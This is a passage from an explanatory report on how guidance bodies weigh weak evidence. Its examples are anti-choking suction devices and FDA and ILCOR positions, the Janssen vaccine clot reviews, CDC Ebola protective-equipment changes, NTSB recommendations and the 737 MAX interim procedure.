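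Even an accurate success rate would not show how many people the device had saved. Users in the second study described 52 of the 186 obstructions as mild or partial, and many people can clear those by coughing. Most users had already tried back blows or thrusts, which may have loosened the object. Rescuers stop when the object comes out, so the last measure they tried gets the credit even if earlier ones helped.

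Reports of injury have similar gaps. In the second study, LifeVac users reported ten injuries or other complications. The researchers attributed two cases of bruising to the device and one eye haemorrhage to the choking. They could not determine the cause of the other seven, which included a torn gullet in a person who had swallowed a sharp piece of plastic and also received back blows. They had no access to medical records, so they may have missed other injuries.

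Dunne and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They concluded in 2022 that their cases should not change practice, and in 2023 called their findings preliminary. But they fairly complain of a double standard, because much of the evidence behind back blows and abdominal thrusts also consists of collected reports with no known total number of cases, including the largest source, a 1979 paper by Redding.

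Studies on manikins help a little because the researchers observe every attempt. In one, the odds of removing the object were 47 times as high with LifeVac as with abdominal thrusts, although the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 389. Dechoker showed no clear advantage (odds ratio 1.22, 0.60 to 2.47). This evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason not to treat all suction devices as one product. Two other studies tested whether people could follow the manufacturers' instructions, and only 57% to 74% of participants kept the LifeVac mask properly in place.

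Bhanderi and Palmer Hill's study of care homes suggests that a device might be most useful for people whom rescuers cannot easily treat in the usual way. Staff reported that Dechoker removed the obstruction in 26 of 27 emergencies. In 16 of them, nobody had tried abdominal thrusts because, according to the reports, residents were in wheelchairs or in bed. But staff had also given no back blows in 8 of the 27 cases. Resuscitation Council UK feared that devices would displace standard treatment in this way.

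### ILCOR's current position

ILCOR has not yet formally assessed these studies. In *2025 International Consensus on First Aid Science With Treatment Recommendations*, Djarv, Douma and colleagues (2025) found 17 new publications on choking. They noted that suction devices were becoming more common, that there were "no treatment recommendations" on them, and that a new systematic review was warranted.

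ILCOR's procedures partly explain why it went no further. Bray, Djarv and colleagues (2026) explain in *2026 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations* that only a full systematic review can create or change a treatment recommendation, and the 2025 work on choking was a quicker evidence update. A good practice statement would not fit either, because ILCOR's criteria for one include high confidence in the net benefit and that the practice is already standard. ILCOR did not review choking in 2026, so its 2025 wording remains the latest.

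A copy of ILCOR's 2022 table of existing recommendations, posted on Guideline Central (2022), includes a weak recommendation "against the routine use" of suction devices. The 2020 review and the 2025 update contain no such recommendation. An instructor who read only the table would think ILCOR had evaluated the devices and decided against them.

### From warning to authorisation in the United States

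American bodies moved towards allowing the devices as a last resort. The American Red Cross completed a review in June 2023. According to ECS Institute (2025), a training company, the review left the standard care unchanged but added an option to consider a device if that care had failed or was not feasible. In a February 2025 email, later added to a post on the blog The Sidebar (2024), the Red Cross stressed that this was an option and "not guideline", and that it did not endorse any device. The list of guidelines in the American Red Cross's *Management of Foreign Body Airway Obstruction* (2023) does not mention the option, so an instructor who relied on that list would not know about it.

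The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first advised the public about anti-choking suction devices in April 2024. It told people to follow established choking protocols and said that nobody had shown the unauthorised devices on sale to be safe and effective. It had received reports of failed suction, bruised faces and scratched throats.

In September 2025 the FDA sent the manufacturer a warning letter, *LifeVac, LLC* (2025), for selling its device without authorisation and continuing after the agency told it in June to stop. The letter repeated the 2024 safety concerns, but its legal basis was the missing authorisation. LifeVac had applied for authorisation in April 2025, and the agency was still considering the application.

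On 4 March 2026 the FDA authorised LifeVac as a second-line treatment and closed the warning letter. The order allows an adult to use the device on someone aged one or over whose airway is completely blocked, after a standard choking protocol has failed (FDA, 2026). The main risk the agency identified was injury or death from choking, which could result if the device delayed the protocol, the user made a mistake, the suction was too weak or the device broke.

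The agency changed its public advice on the same day. FDA (2026) now says people may use an anti-choking device as a second option, but still warns that using one first could delay lifesaving care. It also says the established protocols have a high success rate. This claim is more confident than ILCOR's rating of very low certainty, and the FDA gives no figure to support it. LifeVac was then the only device the FDA had authorised, and the agency had listed several others in an import alert since October 2025.

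A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use, while a guidance body decides whether people should use it. The authorisation therefore does not mean that every school should buy a LifeVac. The guidance body's decision also depends on what else a school could do with the money.

### What the follow-up must answer

The FDA authorised the device on condition that the company collects the evidence that is still missing. This resembles the "approval with research" that health economists describe. The company must study how people use the device in real emergencies and answer five questions:

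- How often does the device resolve the choking?
- What injuries and other adverse events follow, both from the device and from every other procedure that rescuers used?
- Did users call 911 and carry out a standard choking protocol?
- Was the person's airway completely blocked?
- Did using the device delay the start of the protocol?

The order also sets deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
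| 3 April 2026 (30 days after the order) | The company submits a complete study protocol |
| 3 May 2026 (60 days after the order) | The FDA expects to have settled the protocol with the company |
| 6 months after the FDA accepts the protocol | First participant enrolled |
| 18 months after | 20% of participants enrolled |
| 36 months after | 50% enrolled |
| 60 months after | All participants enrolled |
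| 3 months after the study ends | Final report |

The company must report progress every six months until enrolment is complete and once a year after that. If it misses an enrolment target, it must also report on enrolment every three months. It must put the results on the label, and further sales could become illegal if it fails to meet these conditions. If the FDA accepted the protocol on schedule, enrolment could continue until May 2031.

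Whether second-line use does more good than harm depends most on the answers to the questions about protocol use and delay. In Dunne and colleagues' second study, 46 of the 186 users (25%) used the device without first trying a standard measure. With the invented figures given earlier, the benefit disappears when that share reaches 29%. The real threshold could be much higher or lower, but a guidance body cannot assume that people will use a device last just because the label tells them to.

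The FDA does not require the study to have a comparison group. Without one, even a reliable success rate would not show how many people would have recovered if rescuers had continued with back blows and thrusts. The rate will be reliable only if the company finds out about failures. It could enrol people when they buy the device and contact all of them regularly, instead of waiting for them to report a rescue. British care homes, for example, had several thousand Dechoker devices and a form for reporting each use, but the manufacturer received 27 forms in 18 months.

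### Should one injury count for more than one rescue?

ILCOR accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. In 2020 it accepted single reports of injuries, but it counted reports of rescues only in series of at least five cases. In 2025 Djarv and colleagues excluded case reports and case series under their standard criteria but kept the exception for injuries. Taken literally, those rules would exclude reports of 361 apparent rescues, even though a single report of a bruise from a suction mask would be eligible.

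Part of this difference is fair. People often recover from choking without a device, but a stomach rarely ruptures unless something has pressed hard on it. One rupture straight after an abdominal thrust is therefore better evidence of harm than one recovery after using a device is of benefit. Sellers and grateful users also publicise rescues, whereas injuries are easier to miss.

Injury reports cannot show how often injuries happen, just as rescue reports cannot give a success rate. Abdominal thrusts have 52 injury reports and back blows only 4, but people may have used thrusts more often, or doctors may have been more likely to publish injuries from thrusts. A new device will also have few reports because few people have used it. Choking can itself cause injuries, so reviewers should ask how likely each injury would have been without the device.

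The rule also does not detect delay, the harm that worries guidance bodies most. If a bystander wastes a minute assembling a device and the person dies, the death looks like any other death from choking, and no doctor will publish it as an injury from the device. ILCOR can reasonably accept single injury reports to learn which injuries are possible, if it applies the same rule to old and new measures. But to judge whether a device does more harm than good, ILCOR needs records of all uses that show when rescuers started each measure.

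### Choosing the wording

Guidance bodies have used three main phrases to withhold a recommendation, and they commit a body to different things.

| Wording | What the body is telling people | Conditions that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "We advise against" | You will probably be worse off if you use this | Credible evidence or a well-supported mechanism points to harm, or the precaution would displace a better measure, and the likely benefit is too small to make up for it |
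| "We do not support" | We will not endorse this for now | The benefit is uncertain, people are already buying or using the precaution, and an accepted alternative could suffer |
| "We make no recommendation" | We cannot tell whether this does more good than harm | A review found too little evidence on both benefit and harm, and the body has no good reason to favour either side |

A body can advise against something without high certainty. ILCOR strongly recommends against removing ticks with chemicals, heat or ice, although its certainty is very low. People lose almost nothing by following this advice, because they can use tweezers. ILCOR's weak recommendation against blind finger sweeps has a similar basis, since a rescuer who cannot see the object can still use back blows and thrusts.

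Making no recommendation is most acceptable when people can wait for an answer or do not need one. For example, ILCOR has found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against rehydrating with beer after exercise, but people can drink water instead. Someone who is with a choking child and has an anti-choking device within reach needs to know immediately whether to use it.

"We do not support" is the hardest phrase to interpret. A school can reasonably take it as a reason not to buy a device. But a carer who already has one, and has tried back blows and thrusts without success, cannot tell whether Resuscitation Council UK is advising them not to use it. The phrase also lets a body discourage a product without saying whether it expects harm or only lacks evidence of benefit. It is useful as a temporary position, but the body should also say what people who already own the product should do.

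The Red Cross and the FDA say that people "may" use a device once standard measures have failed, which permits its use without claiming that it works. This is reasonable advice for a carer when the remaining alternatives are poor and the known injuries are mostly mild, but it does not help a school decide whether to buy one.

The first-aid body therefore needs to word its advice differently for each question. It can advise against using the device before back blows and thrusts, because the likely harm from delay is high and nobody has shown that the device works better. It can permit people who already own one to use it after those measures have failed. It can make no recommendation on whether schools should buy one until the results of the follow-up study are available, but it can tell them not to cut first-aid training to pay for it.

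## How does a review of cases change medical advice?

The follow-up study of LifeVac may still be enrolling people in 2031. Long before then, the first-aid body will probably hear of individual injuries and deaths, and each time it will have to decide whether to change its advice. It can start with a case review, a structured examination of one or more incidents.

### What cases can and cannot show

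One well-documented case can show that a harm is possible. If a suction device tears a healthy person's gullet and nothing else has touched it, such devices can tear gullets, even if many other people report using them safely. A case can also show how the harm happened. A reviewer might find that the carer fitted the mask upside down or spent a minute looking for it. A trial that counted only survivors would miss these details.

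Reports of harm, like the reports of rescues with choking devices, usually do not include how many times people used the device, so they cannot show how often the harm happens. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show whether a precaution lowers the rate of harm.

Selective reporting biases the evidence further. Doctors report a strange clot in a healthy young woman because it surprises them, but they rarely report a heart attack in a 75-year-old man, even if a drug caused it. Case reports are therefore good at revealing rare, distinctive harms but poor at detecting a modest rise in a common one.

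Hindsight can bias reviewers even when the records are complete. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney (*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. A review can reduce this bias by asking some reviewers to judge the decisions before they learn the outcome. It can also look for cases in which people did the same thing and nobody was hurt.

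### Did the exposure cause the harm?

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient ask a standard set of questions. Did the harm begin a plausible time after the patient took the drug? Could something else explain it? Did the patient recover after stopping the drug (dechallenge)? Did the problem return when the patient took it again (rechallenge)? Rechallenge is more convincing than dechallenge because many illnesses get better by themselves, but few return by coincidence just when a patient restarts a drug.

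Researchers in Toronto turned these questions into a score in 1981. Their Naranjo scale has ten questions and rates a drug as the definite cause at 9 points or more, the probable cause at 5 to 8 and a possible cause at 1 to 4. Recovery after stopping the drug adds one point, and a relapse after restarting it adds two.

Neither test works for a single dose of vaccine, because it can't be withdrawn once given, and it would be unethical to restart any exposure that might kill. Suppose a patient has a clot on a brain scan a week after vaccination and no other apparent cause. She scores two points for the timing, two for the lack of another explanation and one for the scan. Her total of 5 is the lowest score that makes the vaccine a probable cause. The choking device is hard to assess for similar reasons, because the person may also have received back blows and thrusts, and nobody will repeat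 the emergency to find out which measure caused the injury.

When individual cases cannot establish the cause, an advisory body can count them and compare the total with the number it estimates would have occurred anyway.

### Six clots after a vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's covid-19 vaccine, also called the Janssen vaccine. After vaccination, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One of the women had died. The next day, Shimabukuro (2021) presented the cases in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccines. Clinics had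 given 6.86 million doses, so the reporting rate was 0.87 cases per million doses.

Some people develop these brain clots without any vaccine. Shimabukuro estimated how many to expect among vaccinated women aged 20 to 50:

expected cases = doses × yearly background rate × fraction of a year observed

These women had received 1,402,712 doses. The vaccine had been in use for 41 days, and Shimabukuro assumed that each woman had been at risk for half that time, or 5.6% of a year. That is roughly the average if clinics gave the doses at a steady rate. At a background rate of 1 case per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases is 1,402,712 × 0.00001 × 0.056, or 0.79. The background rate was uncertain, so he tried four values.

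| Background rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Six observed cases divided by expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 |

The ratios are slightly too high because at least one of the women was 18 and should not have been counted in the 20 to 50 age group. With five cases, the ratio ranges from about 3 to 13. At the highest background rate, five or more cases would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is not overwhelming evidence, because officials were watching for many conditions at once and could expect an occasional coincidence.

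A larger flaw in the comparison made the vaccine look safer than it was. The background rate covered all clots of this kind, but the six women also had low platelets, a combination so rare that nobody had a good figure for it. According to CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021), Shimabukuro later told the committee that the comparison was "apples and oranges". Michael Streiff, a blood specialist at Johns Hopkins, said he had never seen low platelets in an ordinary patient with such a clot. The expected number of cases should therefore have been much smaller, which would have made the ratio of observed to expected cases much larger.

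Underreporting probably had the same effect. The six cases came from a national database that relies on doctors, patients and others to send in reports. The database also held three reports of brain clots, all with normal platelets, after 182.6 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Even at the lowest background rate in the table, about 35 such clots should have occurred by chance within two weeks of those doses. Many early recipients were elderly, and these clots mostly affect younger people, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the database missed most clots after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, it may also have missed some after the Janssen vaccine. Doctors who had read about similar cases in Europe may have been more likely to report a clot after the Janssen vaccine, so the size of the underreporting effect is unknown.

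The committee also had evidence besides the number of cases. The European cases had followed AstraZeneca's vaccine, which, like Janssen's, uses a modified adenovirus. Laboratories tested five of the six American women for antibodies to PF4, a platelet protein, and all five had them. Streiff explained that such antibodies make platelets clump into clots, which uses up the platelets. Doctors already knew this mechanism from a rare reaction to heparin, the drug they would normally use to treat a clot.

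### From a pause to a preference

The CDC and FDA lifted the pause after ten days, once the committee had reaffirmed its recommendation of the Janssen vaccine. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) sets out the committee's reasons. By 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases, now including clots outside the brain. The rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49, compared with 0.9 in older women.

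The committee compared these cases with the harm covid-19 would do over one month to people without the vaccine. In women aged 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause about one case of clotting. In women aged 18 to 49, a million doses would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths, and cause about seven cases of clotting. Three of the first 15 patients had died, so seven cases might mean one or two deaths. The committee voted 10–4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

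In December the committee met again and voted 15–0 to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Janssen's. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports the figures behind that vote, which cover people vaccinated up to 31 August.

| | At the pause | When the pause ended | December review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6 | 15 | 54 |
| Doses | 6.86 million | 7.98 million | 14.1 million |
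| Cases per million doses | 0.87 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Cases in women aged 18 to 49 | 6 | 13 | 26 |

A ninth patient had died by 2 December, according to Oliver (2021).

The early counts were much too low. Of the 54 patients, 39 had received the vaccine before the pause, but reviewers knew of only 15 when the pause ended. Some of the others had not yet fallen ill, and reports of the rest had not arrived or did not yet meet the case definition. Among people vaccinated before the pause, the rate eventually reached about 4.9 per million, more than twice the rate the committee had seen. Younger women were also overrepresented among the early cases, making up 13 of the first 15 patients but only 26 of the 54.

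Even so, the risk to younger women had barely changed, from 7.0 cases per million in April to 8.0. The alternatives had changed more. In April vaccine was scarce, so the main comparison was between Janssen's vaccine and none. By December the other vaccines were plentiful, and per million women aged 18 to 49, they would keep 4,700 out of hospital over 180 days, compared with 3,729 for Janssen's. Oliver and colleagues still judged the Janssen vaccine better than no vaccine for every adult age group. A body that reviews only the new cases can miss a change in the alternatives, which may justify new advice even if the risk stays the same.

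The cases don't show whether the April warning helped. The rate of clots among people vaccinated afterwards was about 2.5 per million, roughly half the earlier rate, perhaps because younger women chose other vaccines. The warning also told doctors how to recognise and treat the clots, but the share of patients who died did not fall (5 of 39 before the pause, 3 of 15 after it). Oliver and colleagues suspect that severe cases progressed too fast for treatment to help, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

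### Two nurses in Dallas

The US changed its guidance on protective equipment for Ebola after only two nurses had caught the disease, without calculating a rate of infection. On 28 September 2014, an ambulance took a man who had recently arrived from Liberia to a hospital in Dallas. He tested positive for Ebola two days later and died on 8 October. Two nurses who had cared for him then fell ill, and laboratories confirmed Ebola in one on 11 October and the other on 15 October.

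On 20 October 2014, the CDC replaced its guidance on protective equipment for health care workers treating Ebola patients. Live Science's *CDC Updates Its Ebola Guidelines for Health Care Workers* reported that the earlier advice dated from 2008, with an update in August 2014, and that hospitals had used it successfully. CDC's *Tightened Guidance for U.S. Healthcare Workers on Personal Protective Equipment for Ebola* (2014) added three principles: staff should practise repeatedly with the equipment, leave no skin exposed, and have a trained monitor watch them put it on and take it off. The CDC also replaced goggles with full face shields, partly because staff may be tempted to touch fogged goggles with contaminated gloves.

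Ebola spreads through contact with an infected person's blood and body fluids. Investigators had no doubt that the nurses caught it from their patient, but they never found out how. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) says both nurses had worn protective equipment "without reported exposures". A later account, *Ebola in West Africa*, attributes the infections "most likely" to poor preparation, a lack of training and faulty use of equipment in the first days, before the diagnosis. That is plausible, and the nurses themselves complained of chaotic conditions and little guidance. But no one has established whether the virus reached exposed skin, passed from a glove to an eye when a nurse took off her equipment, or took some other route.

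*Ebola Virus Infection among Western Healthcare Workers Unable to Recall the Transmission Route* (Petti, Protano and colleagues, 2016) describes 14 infected health workers, including the Dallas nurses, who could not recall the event that infected them. Petti and colleagues suggest that the workers touched infected fluids without noticing, or caught the virus from people with few or no symptoms. They relied largely on interviews and press reports and chose only cases with no known route, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

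A simple count of the Dallas Ebola cases would have wrongly made protective equipment look harmful. Investigators identified 48 people who had been close to the first patient, or to his fluids or surroundings, without full protection. None of them developed Ebola, but two nurses who wore protective equipment did. The nurses had cared directly for him as he was dying, while many of the 48 had met him earlier in his illness or had only travelled in the same ambulance before it was fully clean.

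There was little positive evidence for the new rules. The CDC noted that three specialist hospitals had followed all three principles without a single infection. But American hospitals had treated only four Ebola patients before the Dallas case, and the specialist hospitals differed from ordinary ones in many other ways, so their record could not show which of the principles mattered, or whether any of them did. *Case Investigations of Infectious Diseases Occurring in Workplaces, United States, 2006–2015* describes the quality of evidence on protective equipment as low.

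The CDC was still right to act. Ebola kills about half of the people it infects, according to *Infection prevention and control measures for Ebola disease and their outcomes from the perspective of health care workers*. Covering skin and supervising the removal of protective equipment would block the known route of infection whichever mistake the nurses had made, and few hospitals would ever need to follow the rules. The potential benefit was so large, and the burden so small, that even a modest chance of the rules working justified them. The director, Tom Frieden, was careful about what the cases had shown. He said that the old recommendations "didn't work for that hospital" and that the new ones reflected expert consensus and a wider margin of safety, according to CIDRAP's *CDC unveils new PPE guidance Ebola*.

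The main risk was that extra equipment would create more chances for error, since each added item is another contaminated item to remove. The CDC addressed this risk by requiring practice and a trained monitor. It also warned that focusing only on equipment gives a false sense of security.

### When should a body look again?

Guidance bodies cannot rely on crises to learn when their advice is out of date. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001), Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 American guidelines and estimated that one in ten such guidelines is outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

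Each ILCOR task force keeps a master list of questions and tries to update every topic at least once every five years. Between updates, it reruns the original literature search in at least one of the original databases. Morley and colleagues write that these searches would ideally run continuously, but in practice the task forces review the results every 12 to 24 months, or less often if they have other ways of spotting new studies.

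As with the choking devices, ILCOR cannot change a treatment recommendation based on such a search alone. The task force must first carry out a full systematic review, post a draft and invite public comment. This prevents a single striking paper from changing the advice, but it can also leave a question open for years. The searches have affected old advice more immediately, leading the task forces to withdraw or convert some recommendations that had no direct support.

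A triggered review starts after an event such as a cluster of injuries, a new trial or a change in the alternatives. The vaccine committee held its first emergency meeting one day after the pause began. Choosing the trigger in advance works better, because people easily explain away each new case. Suppose the first-aid body expects two serious injuries a year from a device, but worries that the true figure may be six.

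| Injuries in a year that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm if the true average is two | Chance of a review if the true average is six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 55% |

The lower trigger is better because a review takes only a few weeks of work. Noticing a real problem sooner is worth a false alarm about once in seven years. If reaching the trigger meant withdrawing the device automatically, the higher one would be easier to defend.

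Living guidelines update individual recommendations whenever important evidence appears, instead of waiting to revise the whole document. A World Health Organization panel used this approach when it began recommending against antibody treatments as omicron spread. The method suits important questions on which new studies arrive quickly. It is expensive, and it works less well for first aid, because people who learned a technique two years ago will not check a website before using it.

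A body can also put an expiry date on its advice, but the date is useful only if the body says what happens after it. Automatic withdrawal makes sense for permission to use an untested product, because it gives the maker a reason to produce evidence. It would be dangerous for advice such as covering exposed skin around Ebola patients, because a sensible precaution could lapse when a committee missed a meeting. That kind of advice should stay in force with a visible warning that its review is overdue. A new date on the page does not prove that the advice was properly reviewed.

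### Do vivid cases cause overreaction?

Critics of changing advice because of case reports can point to the pause in J&J vaccinations. Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021) quotes Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who worried that the decision would lead to a wave of cancellations and relegate the vaccine to a second tier. The share of people willing to take the J&J vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% six days after it began. Survey results differed on how covid-19 vaccination in general was affected. In one survey, 40% of people said they had become more likely to get vaccinated over the past month, while in another, about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to.

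By the committee's own figures, the pause seems to have done older women more harm than good. If a million women aged 50 and over had each waited ten extra days and found no other vaccine, they would have lost about a third of a month's protection, leading to roughly 130 more deaths from covid-19 while preventing about one case of clotting. Far fewer than a million were due for the vaccine in those ten days, and many could get a different one, but the expected harm from waiting still far outweighs the benefit. For women aged 18 to 49, the same calculation gives about two deaths from covid-19 against one or two from clots.

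These estimates did not exist on 13 April, and one purpose of the pause was to produce them. Another was to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, which four of the first six patients had received. Officials could have sent that warning without stopping vaccination. They could also have limited the pause to women under 50, the group that included all of the first six patients, although about half of the eventual patients were men or older women.

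The usual reply is that people die during the wait for reliable rates. In this case, reliable rates would never have come. The CDC had a second monitoring system, based on medical records, which did count everyone vaccinated. By mid-April it had covered about 113,000 Janssen doses and found no cases. By the rule of three, that result was compatible with a rate of up to 27 per million, about 30 times the rate in the reports. At the rate reported in December, the system would have had to cover about 780,000 doses before even three cases could be expected. Given its share of national vaccination, that would have required about 48 million doses nationwide, but Americans had received only about 18 million by mid-December.

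A frightening case is weak evidence of how large a risk is, as critics point out, so the response should be limited, but the case should not be ignored. One credible report of a new kind of harm is enough to start a review and alert doctors. Stopping a useful measure requires stronger grounds, such as several cases with the same unusual features and an acceptable alternative for the people who would go without it. Even a short pause may be hard to reverse, because public trust in the vaccine might not return even if the committee could reaffirm its recommendation within ten days.

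## How do accident investigators turn one accident into a recommendation?

Airliners crash too rarely for investigators to count cases as the vaccine committee did. Investigators often have only one accident to learn from, but they know far more about it than a doctor usually knows about a case. Recorders preserve what the crew said and what the aircraft did, and engineers have the aircraft's design drawings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses this knowledge to recommend precautions, many of which nobody has tested in service.

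### From wreckage to recommendation

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. A major investigation has five steps.

1. Investigators collect recordings, wreckage, maintenance records and interviews, and use them to rule explanations out as well as in.
2. Staff draft findings, a probable cause and recommendations, which the Board's members then debate in public. At the January 2026 meeting on a collision near Washington, the chairwoman, Homendy (2026), said members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time.
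3. The Board addresses each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it, such as a regulator, manufacturer or airline. It can do this at any point in an investigation.
4. The recipient replies. Agencies of the US Department of Transportation have to, as PHMSA, its pipeline regulator, acknowledges. The law gives the department 90 days.
5. The Board publishes a status for the recommendation and updates it until the matter is closed, usually several years later.

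The Board does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. In its NTSB's *Status Explanation* page, it defines more than a dozen statuses, of which these matter most:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the Board asked |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the Board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective in another way |
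| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board that the measure would not work, would cause other problems or was unnecessary |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the Board sees no point in arguing further |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the Board once complete |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the Board is still trying to persuade it |

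"Reconsidered" is a valuable status for untested precautions, because it gives recipients a public way to show that the Board was wrong.

### Advice without the power to order

Congress gave the power to write aviation rules to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB asks what would have prevented an accident, while the FAA must also consider whether a whole industry could comply and at what cost. For a major rule, the FAA normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and estimates whether the benefits justify the costs.

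This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator without having to defend rules of their own, but it also causes delay. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by student and television journalists, describes safety improvements that stalled for years over costs and competing priorities.

Sometimes the NTSB and the FAA disagree. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to put all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that it had dealt with the problem through its existing approach and a new rule requiring more operators to have formal safety management systems. The NTSB did not accept such systems as a substitute for common standards, but it closed the recommendation in 2025 because the FAA would do nothing more.

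The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent. The acceptance rates below are based on the year's results in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share of closures | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 113 | 12 | 90% | Not given |
| Transport Department agencies and Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |
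| FAA alone | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |

The NTSB's web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures for the same year. It doesn't explain why its counts differ, though the acceptance rate is similar at 88%.

The 90% figure makes the system look better than it is because it leaves out recommendations that recipients are still resisting. The FAA was resisting four times as many recommendations as it closed all year. Acceptance also shows only that a recipient did what the Board asked, not that accidents became less common.

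### A causal chain instead of a comparison

Accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and look for a point where a remedy could interrupt it. They seldom measure how well the remedy works, whereas a GRADE panel compares what happens to people with and without a precaution. The Board does not attach a certainty rating to its advice, but under GRADE, evidence from a single accident would normally rate as very low certainty.

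That rating would be too harsh when investigators understand the design. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. NTSB investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail. Without the ring, a nut unscrewed in flight, the mechanism came apart and the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's pitch. At the Board's request, the manufacturer now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. A trial would add almost nothing, because engineers know what the ring is for and what happens without it. The doctors who prescribed heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s had no comparable knowledge of the body.

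The reasoning is much weaker when a remedy depends on what people will do. After the Washington collision, the Board recommended yearly training to help air traffic controllers spot threats and errors. The training may well help, but a trained controller can still miss a conflict when busy. However closely investigators study one collision, they can't tell from it how often training would prevent another.

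### An interim procedure for the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it told pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, by switching off the electric trim motor and turning a wheel by hand. This was an interim measure while Boeing worked on a software change.

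The procedure would work only if pilots recognised the problem within seconds, while the control column shook and several warnings about speed and altitude appeared at once. The NTSB examined this assumption in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator during the aircraft's development, but it had simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the failed sensor that would cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings. A GRADE panel would call this indirect evidence, because the tests left out the conditions that made the task hard.

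Experience in service was little more reassuring. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the trim motor. Their report of the flight left out important details. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, which the next crew did not.

In December 2018 the FAA finished its own risk analysis, which projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the software stayed as it was, or roughly one every two or three years. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would give about 150 accidents.

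FAA officials judged the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing would need. But a long-run average was a poor guide to those months, because one MAX had already crashed when only a small part of the eventual fleet was flying. The FAA had no direct evidence that ordinary crews could carry out the procedure in a real emergency. It could have quickly obtained better indirect evidence by testing airline pilots in a simulator with all the warnings active.

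In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The crew did switch off the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB later disagreed about how much the crew's handling of the aircraft, especially its speed, had contributed to the crash. Either way, the crew knew about the procedure and could not save the aircraft with it.

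The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, later than many other regulators. When it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. This permanent remedy made the emergency much less likely, whereas the interim one had relied on pilots to recover from it.

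### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a standard helicopter route along the Potomac River.

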